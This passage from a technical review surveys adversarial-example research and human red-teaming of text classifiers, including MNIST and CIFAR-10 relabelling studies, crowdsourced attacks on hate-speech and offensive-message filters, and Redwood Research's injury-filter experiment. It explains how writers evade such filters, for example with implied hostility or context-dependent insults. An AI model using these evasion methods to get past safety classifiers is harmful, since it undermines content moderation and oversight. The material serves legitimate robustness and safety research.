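Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand sizeable perturbations. To turn an 8 into something else, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training digits of other classes and picked the closest match, perhaps a 3. One version of the attack limited the number of altered pixels. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and applied only some of them, for example by erasing only the strokes that close the left side of the 8. Another version could alter every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

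The program made 100 images for each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| Few pixels altered (about 26 on average in successful cases) | 55% |
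| Each pixel altered by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Each pixel altered by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel altered by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Each pixel altered by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The labellers were reliable, since they all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. So when most of them called an altered 8 a 3, the alteration had almost certainly changed which digit the image showed.

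The researchers then ran several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. On digits altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, an undefended network agreed with the people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist perturbations agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. The defended networks also did worse than the undefended one when the attack altered only a few pixels. They had learned to ignore some changes that affected how people labelled the digits.

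One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its correct answer. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 digits altered by program, but it agreed with the human labels on only about 60% of them (the paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

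These percentages depend mostly on the digits. A classifier that always keeps its original label agrees with people only on the images they didn't relabel. People relabelled 37% of the digits altered by program and 88% of those altered by hand, so the classifier would agree with them on 63% and 12%. Any other classifier with the same guarantee would have done about as badly. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label on images where that label was no longer correct.

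A limit of 0.4 is very generous, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every pixel the same grey and erase the digit. One could therefore object that networks shouldn't have been required to resist such large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that a smaller limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Networks trained against perturbations below 0.1 also did worse on the invariance examples than the undefended network did.

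Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial two-class problem to explain how such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test data. The class *z* is +1 or −1, and the feature *x*₁ = *z*/2 determines the label that people give. A second feature, *x*₂, has little to do with the class in general, but it nearly always equals *z* in the tidy training set.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of *x*₁, which is ±0.5, but not the sign of *x*₂, which is ±1. Training against this attacker therefore favours *x*₂, a shortcut that also works on the test data because they come from the same clean dataset as the training data. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels seems to be a similarly robust shortcut for recognising an 8.

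Developers can vary a feature at random during training if they know it is irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before perturbing them. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on the invariance examples, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. Developers can also add human-labeled invariance examples to the training data.

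### Photographs that stopped showing their class

This criticism is easier to make of MNIST, where the perturbation limits are so loose, than of CIFAR-10, where the limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the colour range. Bartoldson and colleagues trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test photographs. The researchers then examined the 2,629 it got wrong.

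GPT-4 and three members of the team labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

So in most cases the classifier had misclassified an image whose original label still applied. But 28% of its recorded errors, or about 7% of the test set, were on images that apparently no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues describe 39% of these invalid images, about 280, as deceptive, meaning that most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The researchers describe the rest as ambiguous, with no clear object.

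A deceptive image can stay in the training data with a new label if people clearly see a new class in it, but an ambiguous image may have no valid label. Bartoldson and colleagues looked mainly at test images, but their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used during training also produce invalid images.

They also estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. On average, the three labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. Adding the 7,371 images that the classifier got right gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. This assumes that people would have labelled all 7,371 correctly, but they never saw those images. If they had mislabelled 2% of those, the estimate would fall to about 89%.

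The labellers' accuracy on the unaltered images also complicates the estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals. If that means percentage points, the labellers got only about 89% of the originals right. Roughly three of the nine and a half points between the ceiling and 100% would then come from photographs that were hard to label before they were attacked. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and the ones the classifier got wrong probably include many of the hardest to recognise.

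The ceiling also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the perturbations were made to fool one classifier. An attack made to fool people might have lowered their score further. The figure is best taken as a rough estimate, since it comes from only three people, all from the research team. The count of 727 is also a rough estimate, because it depends on the rule for validity and on who did the labelling.

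Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes and extrapolated their results. They predicted that accuracy on perturbed images would level off near 90%, close to the human figure, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. The remaining 10% may be largely invalid images. But the extrapolation is long and the human figure comes from three people, so the close match could be partly luck.

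When the researchers removed the 727 invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A correction like this has to be made separately for each classifier, because an attack on a different network would alter the same photograph differently and might leave its class clear.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly tested related questions instead of repeating this one with more labellers. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images with perturbations within 8/255. One perturbation had changed a classifier's answer from "house" to "road", the other from "sea" to "mountain", and the audience largely agreed with the new answers. This is consistent with the deceptive images on CIFAR-10, but it is an anecdote about two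 images. The audience also chose from a short list of classes, and Fort helped to design the defence under attack.

His note also documents a simpler way for an image to lose its original label. Another team had reported breaking that defence, but their code contained an error. It limited the change in each round of the attack to 8/255 but started each new round from the already altered image, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160/255. The team, which included Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake. Anyone who copies labels onto attacked images should therefore measure the total distance from the original, since such a bug can produce many wrong labels without warning.

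Other attacks visibly alter an image without changing its class. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), people sorted photographs covered with geometric masks into ten classes. They were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level, while most classifiers' accuracy often fell sharply from the easy level onwards. Copying the original labels would have been safe for these images, though the test used only 25 per level.

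To check whether an image has kept its label, somebody therefore has to ask people what it shows, because asking whether they notice a change is a poor test. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to judge whether images looked modified, and found that none of the six attacks they tested was imperceptible. That finding matters to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't establish whether the labels still apply. An obvious change of colour can leave a dog looking like a dog, while some of the CIFAR-10 photographs lost their class under perturbations within 8/255.

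### When perturbations influence people

How people are asked for a label also matters, because a perturbation can influence them without changing the label they would give under normal conditions. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, with a layer in front that imitated the blur of the human eye. The perturbations were large, changing each colour value by up to 32 levels. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which disturbed the image about as much but no longer lined up with it.

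They found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People's error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. When another group had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. So most people still gave the original label, even with a perturbation four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

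Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. They showed people two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two levels, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a network the attack had not been built against scored 85.3%. The effect is real, since it appeared across hundreds of participants, but it is very little evidence about labels, because people could choose a version without believing that the omelette was a cat. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

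Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's label for an image. In one experiment, 200 people saw perturbed digits and had to say which other digit a network had classified each one as. About 89% of them did better than chance. This doesn't mean that the perturbations had fooled them, since someone can see a 4 and still understand why a network might have classified it as a 7.

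Zhou and Firestone also used patterns that had no original class, such as a golden blob that a network called a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. In a version that asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but chance was about 2% and participants had to pick one of the labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to nearly chance.

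If labellers are asked to guess the machine's answer, or to choose between two classes that don't fit, their answers will look like labels but won't identify what the image shows. Labellers should be asked for the object's class, given enough time, and allowed to answer "none of these".

Even with good instructions, people sometimes report a new class, particularly when the perturbation was made against a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations made against networks trained to be robust strongly changed the category people saw, while those made against ordinary networks did not. The title's "wormholes" are these short routes from one human category to another.

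A plausible reason is that robust networks ignore the faint noise that fools ordinary networks and means nothing to people. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change something more substantial, such as an outline, which people also use to recognize objects. If this is right, the original labels become less reliable as classifiers become more robust, and developers need to check more of them.

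Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust classifiers often disagree with people, so they can't be relied on to check whether an image keeps its label. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of four robust networks gave confident, conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

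Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50% because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them. Surprisingly, no network did clearly better than the others.

The fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher scores on robustness tests didn't agree with people more often. Since the pictures were not small alterations of photographs, the study doesn't show how often a label copied from the original image is wrong for the perturbed one. It does suggest that a robust network's label is a poor replacement for a human one.

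### Predictive patterns that people overlook

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why so many classifiers react to perturbations that people ignore. They argue that classifiers learn faint patterns in photographs that help predict the class, in ordinary test images as well as training images. People don't use these patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them. On this view, an attacker who makes a network call a cat a dog has added real evidence of "dog" that people overlook.

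Their main experiment deliberately departs from the practice, discussed above, of keeping the original label. They took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, chose a target class, and perturbed the photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class. They then saved the perturbed image with the target class as its label, so a cat perturbed towards "dog" was labelled "dog". To a person, nearly all the images looked mislabelled.

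They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. When the target classes were random, it got about 63% right, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations. In a harder version, each class had a fixed wrong target, so all cats, for instance, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would get nearly every test photograph wrong. This one got about 44% right, so the faint patterns must have influenced it more than the features people see.

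Wallace (2019) offered another interpretation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was right about 63% of the time. He then trained a new network only on the training photographs that the first had got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. The new network got 49.7% of the ordinary test photographs right, even though none of its training photographs had been perturbed.

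Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Even wrong answers carry information about how the first network classifies. If that network mistakes a frog for a cat, the frog probably shares some features with the cats in its training data. In another test, a network trained to read digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then read about 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argues that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of distillation, because its labels also came from a trained network and the new network recovered part of what that network had learned.

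Ilyas and colleagues replied that this fits their account, because a new network could not learn to recognise real dogs from the perturbations unless they contained something that real dogs have. Distillation describes how information passes to the new network, and that information consists of the faint patterns. The reply seems right on this point, but Wallace's result does weaken the experiment as evidence. If a network can learn so much from false labels on unaltered photographs, success with false labels on perturbed ones is less surprising, and it doesn't show that every perturbation works by adding a useful pattern.

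*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave a reason to doubt that every perturbation exploits real patterns. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others. New networks trained on those images, with the target classes as labels, did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Adversarial images therefore seem to exploit real patterns in some cases and quirks of a single network in others.

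The effect of training on the original label depends on why the perturbation works. If a perturbed cat contains a pattern that real dogs share, training the classifier to label it "cat" discourages it from using a pattern that helps on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy on those may fall. No useful pattern is lost if the perturbation only exploits a quirk. In both cases "cat" is still the right label if people see a cat, and the results of Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that they nearly always do when the perturbation is small and made using an ordinary network.

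## Inputs that people write to fool the classifier

Copying an old label onto an altered input is riskier with text than with photographs, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers who wanted adversarial text have therefore often asked some people to write it and others to check the labels. This also finds errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which most selection rules miss. People who try to fool a classifier often succeed within minutes.

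The trials described here date from 2019 to 2023 and used classifiers much smaller than today's language models, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest. The trials are still useful because several of them tested whether training a classifier on inputs written to fool it improves it in general, or only makes it better at resisting the kind of people who wrote them.

### One round of collection

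Suppose a classifier labels posts "hate" or "not hate", and a writer has to write a hateful post that it labels "not hate". She writes, "Our street has been so peaceful since the refugees left," and records "hate" as the intended label. The classifier gives "hate" a probability of 0.04. If it had labeled the post "hate", she would have seen that label and tried again.

The low score may be correct, because the writer may have misjudged her own sentence, so three other labellers read the post. Two agree that it insults refugees by implication, while the third thinks it could be an innocent remark about noise. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) sent such a post to an expert if at least two labellers objected to its label. Only one objects here, so the label "hate" stands.

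From the second round onwards, the team also had annotators rewrite posts, changing as little as possible to reverse the label. Here the writer could replace "the refugees left" with "the roadworks finished", and another labeller would confirm that the new post is "not hate". A classifier can't get both posts right by relying on the words they share. The team adds both posts to the training set and retrains the classifier, and in the next round the writers try to fool the new version. If it has learned to recognise this kind of insinuation, the writers have to find a different weakness.

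The check by other people matters because a writer can seem to fool the classifier by giving the wrong label. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how often apparent successes hold up. Their classifier read a short passage and a statement, and judged whether the passage made the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and had five attempts (ten in later rounds) to write a statement that fit the label but that the classifier misjudged. Two people then checked each apparent success, and a third broke ties. If the writer and the checkers still disagreed, the team discarded the statement.

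Over three rounds, the classifier disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the statements, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label on only 9.5%, about half of the apparent failures. The classifier wasn't necessarily right about the rest, since some of those statements were probably ambiguous, and a filter based on agreement removes ambiguous statements along with bad ones.

Confirmed failures were also much more useful than unchecked statements when Nie and colleagues trained classifiers on equal amounts of each. In the later rounds, classifiers trained on the unchecked statements were no more accurate than chance.

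A classifier can also learn writers' habits instead of the task. In the second round of the hate-speech project, some annotators wrote many posts from a single sentence pattern, changing only the group they named. This covered many groups quickly and exploited a known weakness, but the posts were so alike that they were easy to learn, and Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. They also noticed that the classifier did substantially worse on posts by annotators whose work was not in the training data. After that, they took about half of each test set from such annotators. The effect was smaller for Nie and colleagues, who hired a larger crowd. Their best classifier got 55.1% of all test statements right, and 52.0% of those by writers whose work was not in its training data.

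### Whether classifiers become harder to fool

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the loop to detect offensive messages. They counted a message as offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Their first classifier was trained on comments by Wikipedia editors. Crowdworkers could earn up to five points, one for each offensive message that the classifier marked as safe, and had two attempts at each point. Each round produced 1,000 successful messages. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

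The hate-speech project was larger and used 20 trained annotators instead of an anonymous crowd. Its first classifier had trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets, and its annotators added 41,255 entries over four rounds.

In all three projects, writers succeeded less often after the first round:

| Round | Offensive messages: average score out of 5 | Passages and statements: confirmed errors | Hate speech: classifier's error rate |
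|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 18.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 8.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 8.6% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 2.89 (replies in a conversation) | – | 27.7% |

These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because more than the classifier changed between rounds. Nie and colleagues switched to a stronger type of network after the first round, which must explain part of the drop from 18.3% to 8.1%. In the third round they added passages from news, fiction and other genres. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate continued to fall, to 6.9%. Vidgen and colleagues kept the same type of network throughout, but from the second round half of their entries were rewrites, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's answers. That may have lowered the error rate. But the annotators were also becoming more skilled, so the classifier could have improved between the third and fourth rounds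 even though the error rate stayed flat.

A fixed test set avoids most of these problems. On the test posts from the fourth round, the original hate-speech classifier had an average F1 score of 60.9 across the two classes, and the fourth classifier scored 76.0. F1, which has a maximum of 100, combines precision with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches. The comparison favours the original classifier, because the annotators had written those posts to fool the fourth one. But the second classifier, trained after one round of adversarial data, did no better on these posts than the original.

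The last row of the offensive-message column shows that the improvement can be narrow. In that round, workers continued a conversation instead of writing a standalone message, and they tried to fool the classifier trained on all three earlier rounds. Their average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89. One worker replied to a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context.

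The classifier was trained on isolated messages and had no access to the conversation. When Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on these replies, the best design scored 66.4 with the earlier turns as input and 59.0 without them. More rounds of training on isolated messages would not have fixed this, because the input lacked the information needed to recognise the insult.

### Whether the improvement carries over to ordinary inputs

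Most users of a classifier are not trying to fool it, so it also matters how it does on inputs that nobody wrote for that purpose. Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and compared the effects of training on the two collections. All the classifiers also trained on the Wikipedia comments. The F1 scores, here for the offensive class only, were:

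| Added training messages | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no classifier to beat | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 written with no classifier to beat | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| 3,000 written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, because every message in the last column had got past the original classifier. The adversarial messages helped most in that column, but they helped less than ordinary messages in the middle column and made the classifier worse on the Wikipedia comments.

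Nearly all of that loss came from false alarms. Precision on the Wikipedia comments fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of flagged comments that were harmless roughly doubled, while recall rose from 82% to 86%. Training on ordinary offensive messages lowered precision by only three points. The difference may be because the adversarial messages contained much less profanity and relied more on figurative language or knowledge of the world. A classifier that learns to flag messages without obviously offensive words is likely to flag more harmless ones.

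The workers also looked only for harmful messages that the classifier would miss, not for harmless ones that it would flag, and the safe training examples came from ordinary small talk. Vidgen and colleagues asked for both kinds of error, and their results suggest that this helps. They tested each classifier on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short texts designed to test for specific weaknesses. After the first round, in which 65% of the entries were hateful, the classifier recognised 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless texts than the original classifier had recognised. The later rounds contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, many of them in nearly identical pairs. The final classifier got 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones right.

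Overall accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but the test was not fully independent because annotators in the second round worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to the ones HateCheck tests. Only 21 entries matched HateCheck texts when capitals and punctuation were ignored, so copying explains very little of the gain. Training on the same kinds of weakness could explain more of it. HateCheck's texts are also short and constructed, so a high score on them doesn't show how well the classifier would do on real posts.

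Nie and colleagues found that adding their data left accuracy on two standard test sets of ordinary inputs almost unchanged, at about 93% and 91%. One likely reason is that they mixed the new statements with more than 900,000 ordinary examples. They also kept the statements that had failed to fool the classifier. Accuracy on the standard tests changed very little even when they replaced some of the ordinary data with adversarial data, keeping the total the same.

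#### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool, which none of the projects above did. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and the third simply wrote questions. The models answered questions by picking out words from a passage rather than choosing among fixed classes, but the collection loop was the same. All three groups saw the same passages, wrote five questions about each, and received the same base pay, with a bonus for every question that fooled the model.

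The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions for a passage had fooled BERT, for example, the first set included those two, the second included two of the five chosen at random, and the third included two questions from the group that wrote without a model. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

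They trained several models on these sets of about 11,300 questions. The results for one of them, RoBERTa, show the pattern well. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| Training questions | Test: written to fool RoBERTa | Test: numerical reasoning (DROP) | Test: biomedicine | Test: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 33.8 |
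| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 21.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 |
| Written without a model | 12.8 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 44.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions and on DROP, which was also collected adversarially. On most other datasets, training on ordinary questions worked better. BERT trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than BERT trained on adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets, and by more than ten points on six of those nine.

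The top two rows show a more surprising result. Keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT gave worse results on all three outside datasets in the table. Those questions left out much of what BERT already did well. Among about 1,100 questions that Kaushik and colleagues set aside for development, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", but only 50 of those that had fooled BERT did. Workers had apparently noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets few examples involving dates, although readers often ask about them.

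Mixing in the 23,100 questions from the original training set reduced the damage. On biomedicine, RoBERTa then scored 45.7 with the randomly chosen adversarial questions, 43.1 with the ordinary ones, and still only 41.2 with the questions that had fooled BERT. Discarding the questions that failed to fool the model therefore seems to be a mistake, at least when the labels are sound.

#### Twenty rounds on ten passages

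A possible objection to this experiment is that it stopped after one round. Nobody retrained BERT, so writers had no reason to move on from its first weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when writing and retraining continue for many rounds. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages. Workers wrote statements about the passages, and the classifier judged whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without a classifier, another against one that never changed, and a third against one that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round. The team kept a statement if all of its labellers agreed, with a minimum of three, or if four out of five did.

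The test consisted of almost 1,000 statements about the same passages, which the researchers and other specialists wrote without trying to fool any particular classifier. In the first four rounds, ordinary statements gave the best results. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial statements continued to help. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on statements from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

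Retraining between rounds helped, since the third group's statements also gave better results than the second group's. Workers could keep exploiting the same weaknesses in a fixed classifier, but with retraining their sentences became steadily more complex and the final collection was more varied. A model that saw only the statements, without the passages, predicted the right label for 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of ordinary statements, so they contained fewer accidental clues to the label.

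The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained a different kind of network on the same statements. That network reached 85.8% accuracy with the third group's statements and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, or about 16% fewer errors. Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value in the long run because adding more ordinary statements had almost stopped helping.

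These results partly agree with those of Kaushik and colleagues, because both experiments found that one round of adversarial data is a poor substitute for ordinary data. Adversarial data did better in later rounds, but on new statements about passages already in the training data, which had roughly 700 statements for each passage. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two outside datasets, training on any of the three collections left accuracy about where it was before. So 20 rounds helped the classifier cover a small domain thoroughly, but there is no sign that it learned to reason better about other texts.

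A moderation team's situation may be closer to the one with ten passages, because the team applies one policy to one platform and can repeat the loop for years. But a platform's users discuss far more than ten subjects, and those subjects change, so the team can't count on the same 26% reduction in errors. On this evidence, the safest course is to add adversarial inputs while keeping the ordinary ones, and to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic after every round.

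### Imitating a small number of human attacks

If many rounds are necessary, the cost of writers becomes the main obstacle. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator to imitate human examples, aiming to make more use of each one. Given an existing passage and a label, the generator learned to produce the kind of statement that a human adversary had written for that label. In a second version, a small classifier steered the generator towards text with the intended label. One output combined a human statement about population growth in Nassau County with another about a ski resort to claim that the resort's population had grown.

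They deliberately used a generator no more capable than the classifier that people had fooled, so that any improvement would come from the method and not from a stronger model's knowledge. They trained on the first round of statements that Nie and colleagues had collected and tested on all three rounds. The table shows accuracy with and without the imitations. For comparison, the last row gives the result that Nie and colleagues reported for the same type of network after training on two rounds of human statements:

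| Adversarial training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human statements from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, with imitations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Human statements from rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |

The imitations improved the classifier nearly as much on the second round as real second-round statements did, and more on the third. Training details may differ between the two papers, but the baselines are almost identical, so the comparison is probably fair. According to Sinha and colleagues, the method can help with as few as 500 human examples. Synthetic attacks generated without the human examples made the classifier less robust to attacks written by people.

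However, the gains are less impressive than they look. Guessing among the three labels gives 33% accuracy. Nie and colleagues also trained a network on all three rounds without showing it the passages, and it still got 46.3% right on the second round and 42.8% on the third. A classifier can therefore get above 40% by learning how people tend to phrase statements for each label. Some of the benefit of both the imitations and the human statements may come from this.

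On hate speech, the classifier improved more on attacks from the same round as the training examples than on attacks from a later round. The probability that it gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a harmless one rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on the same round, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 on the later one.

The inputs in the later rounds were also fixed in advance. People had written them to fool other classifiers, some of them larger, and Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody attacked the classifier trained on imitations. Their experiment shows that existing attacks became less effective, but real adversaries would look for weaknesses in the new classifier.

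A generated statement may not have the intended label, which is why the second version included a classifier to guide generation. Surprisingly, a low rate of wrong labels didn't predict which generator would help most, and neither did similarity to human attacks or success at fooling the classifier. To find out whether generated examples are useful, a team therefore has to train a classifier on them and test it against attacks written by people.

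### When a single failure matters

The studies discussed so far measured average error rates. But some classifiers must almost never miss a case, for example because one miss could do serious harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a harmless version of this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character suffered a new injury.

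The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets of fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, and another language model paraphrased these to produce more. In a third stage, contractors used an editing tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Other contractors labelled all the new snippets, and the team trained a new classifier after each stage. If a labeller was unsure whether a snippet was injurious, the team treated it as injurious in training.

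The main measure was how long a contractor needed to find a failure:

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three stages | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues took more care with this measurement than the earlier projects had. In the main experiment with the tool, they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without saying which, so that an increase in the contractors' skill would not be mistaken for an improvement in the classifier. The doubling is therefore convincing, though the 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67. Failures of the final classifier also tended to fool the earlier ones, so they were mostly old weaknesses that training hadn't fixed rather than new ones it had created.

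But a contractor could still find a failure in less than half an hour. That would not delay a determined attacker much, and it is far short of the reliability the project aimed for.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary snippets. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious snippets. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement. The team had labelled 100,033 snippets for this comparison. Once classifiers are reliable enough, comparing them on random inputs takes a very large number of labels, which is one reason to measure search time instead.

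The low miss rate was largely due to a strict threshold. The classifier blocked a snippet if it gave injury a probability of more than about 0.2%, so it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage because the language model could write another continuation, and raters found the accepted ones about as good as unfiltered text. But a classifier that blocked a quarter of users' harmless messages would be unusable. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that such strict thresholds may not work for other tasks.

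The researchers also doubt that their contractors were strong enough adversaries. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the more robust classifiers, and when the researchers used the tool themselves they found clearer injuries. The measured search time may depend as much on the contractors' habits as on the classifier. The researchers expect a larger model to make fewer errors, since many failures probably came from poor understanding of the text. But they argue that the basic problem would remain, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

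Borderline cases raise a different difficulty, because people can disagree about whether they are failures. In the worst failure from a sample of ten inputs used against the original classifier, one character reminds another that his injured hand is his only one. In the worst from a similar sample against the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her. The sentence implies that he has died, but it is debatable whether it introduces a new injury.

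Something similar may have happened with hate speech. Agreement among the annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. It fell partly because annotators had begun to imitate real posts, which contained more implicit hostility. But the posts most likely to fool a classifier were also often implicitly hostile. Across the rounds in which annotators recorded the type of hate, the classifiers got 46% of such posts wrong, against 18% of threats. As a classifier learns to handle the clear cases, more of its remaining errors are likely to be on inputs where one labeller's answer is not enough.

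## Several labellers on one input

Asking more people about an input can correct a mistake by the first labeller or show that people read the input in different ways. With only a handful of labels, these two cases often look the same. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three older datasets. Two of the datasets use the same three-way task as Adversarial NLI, in which people judge a statement against a short passage.

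One passage describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. In another, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Five people first labelled each pair, and both times three chose "definitely correct" and two chose "neither". 100 new people then labelled each pair. They split 50 to 50 on the parachute, but 93 chose "neither" for the headphones, so the original majority label for the headphones was probably an error.

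### The Dawid–Skene model

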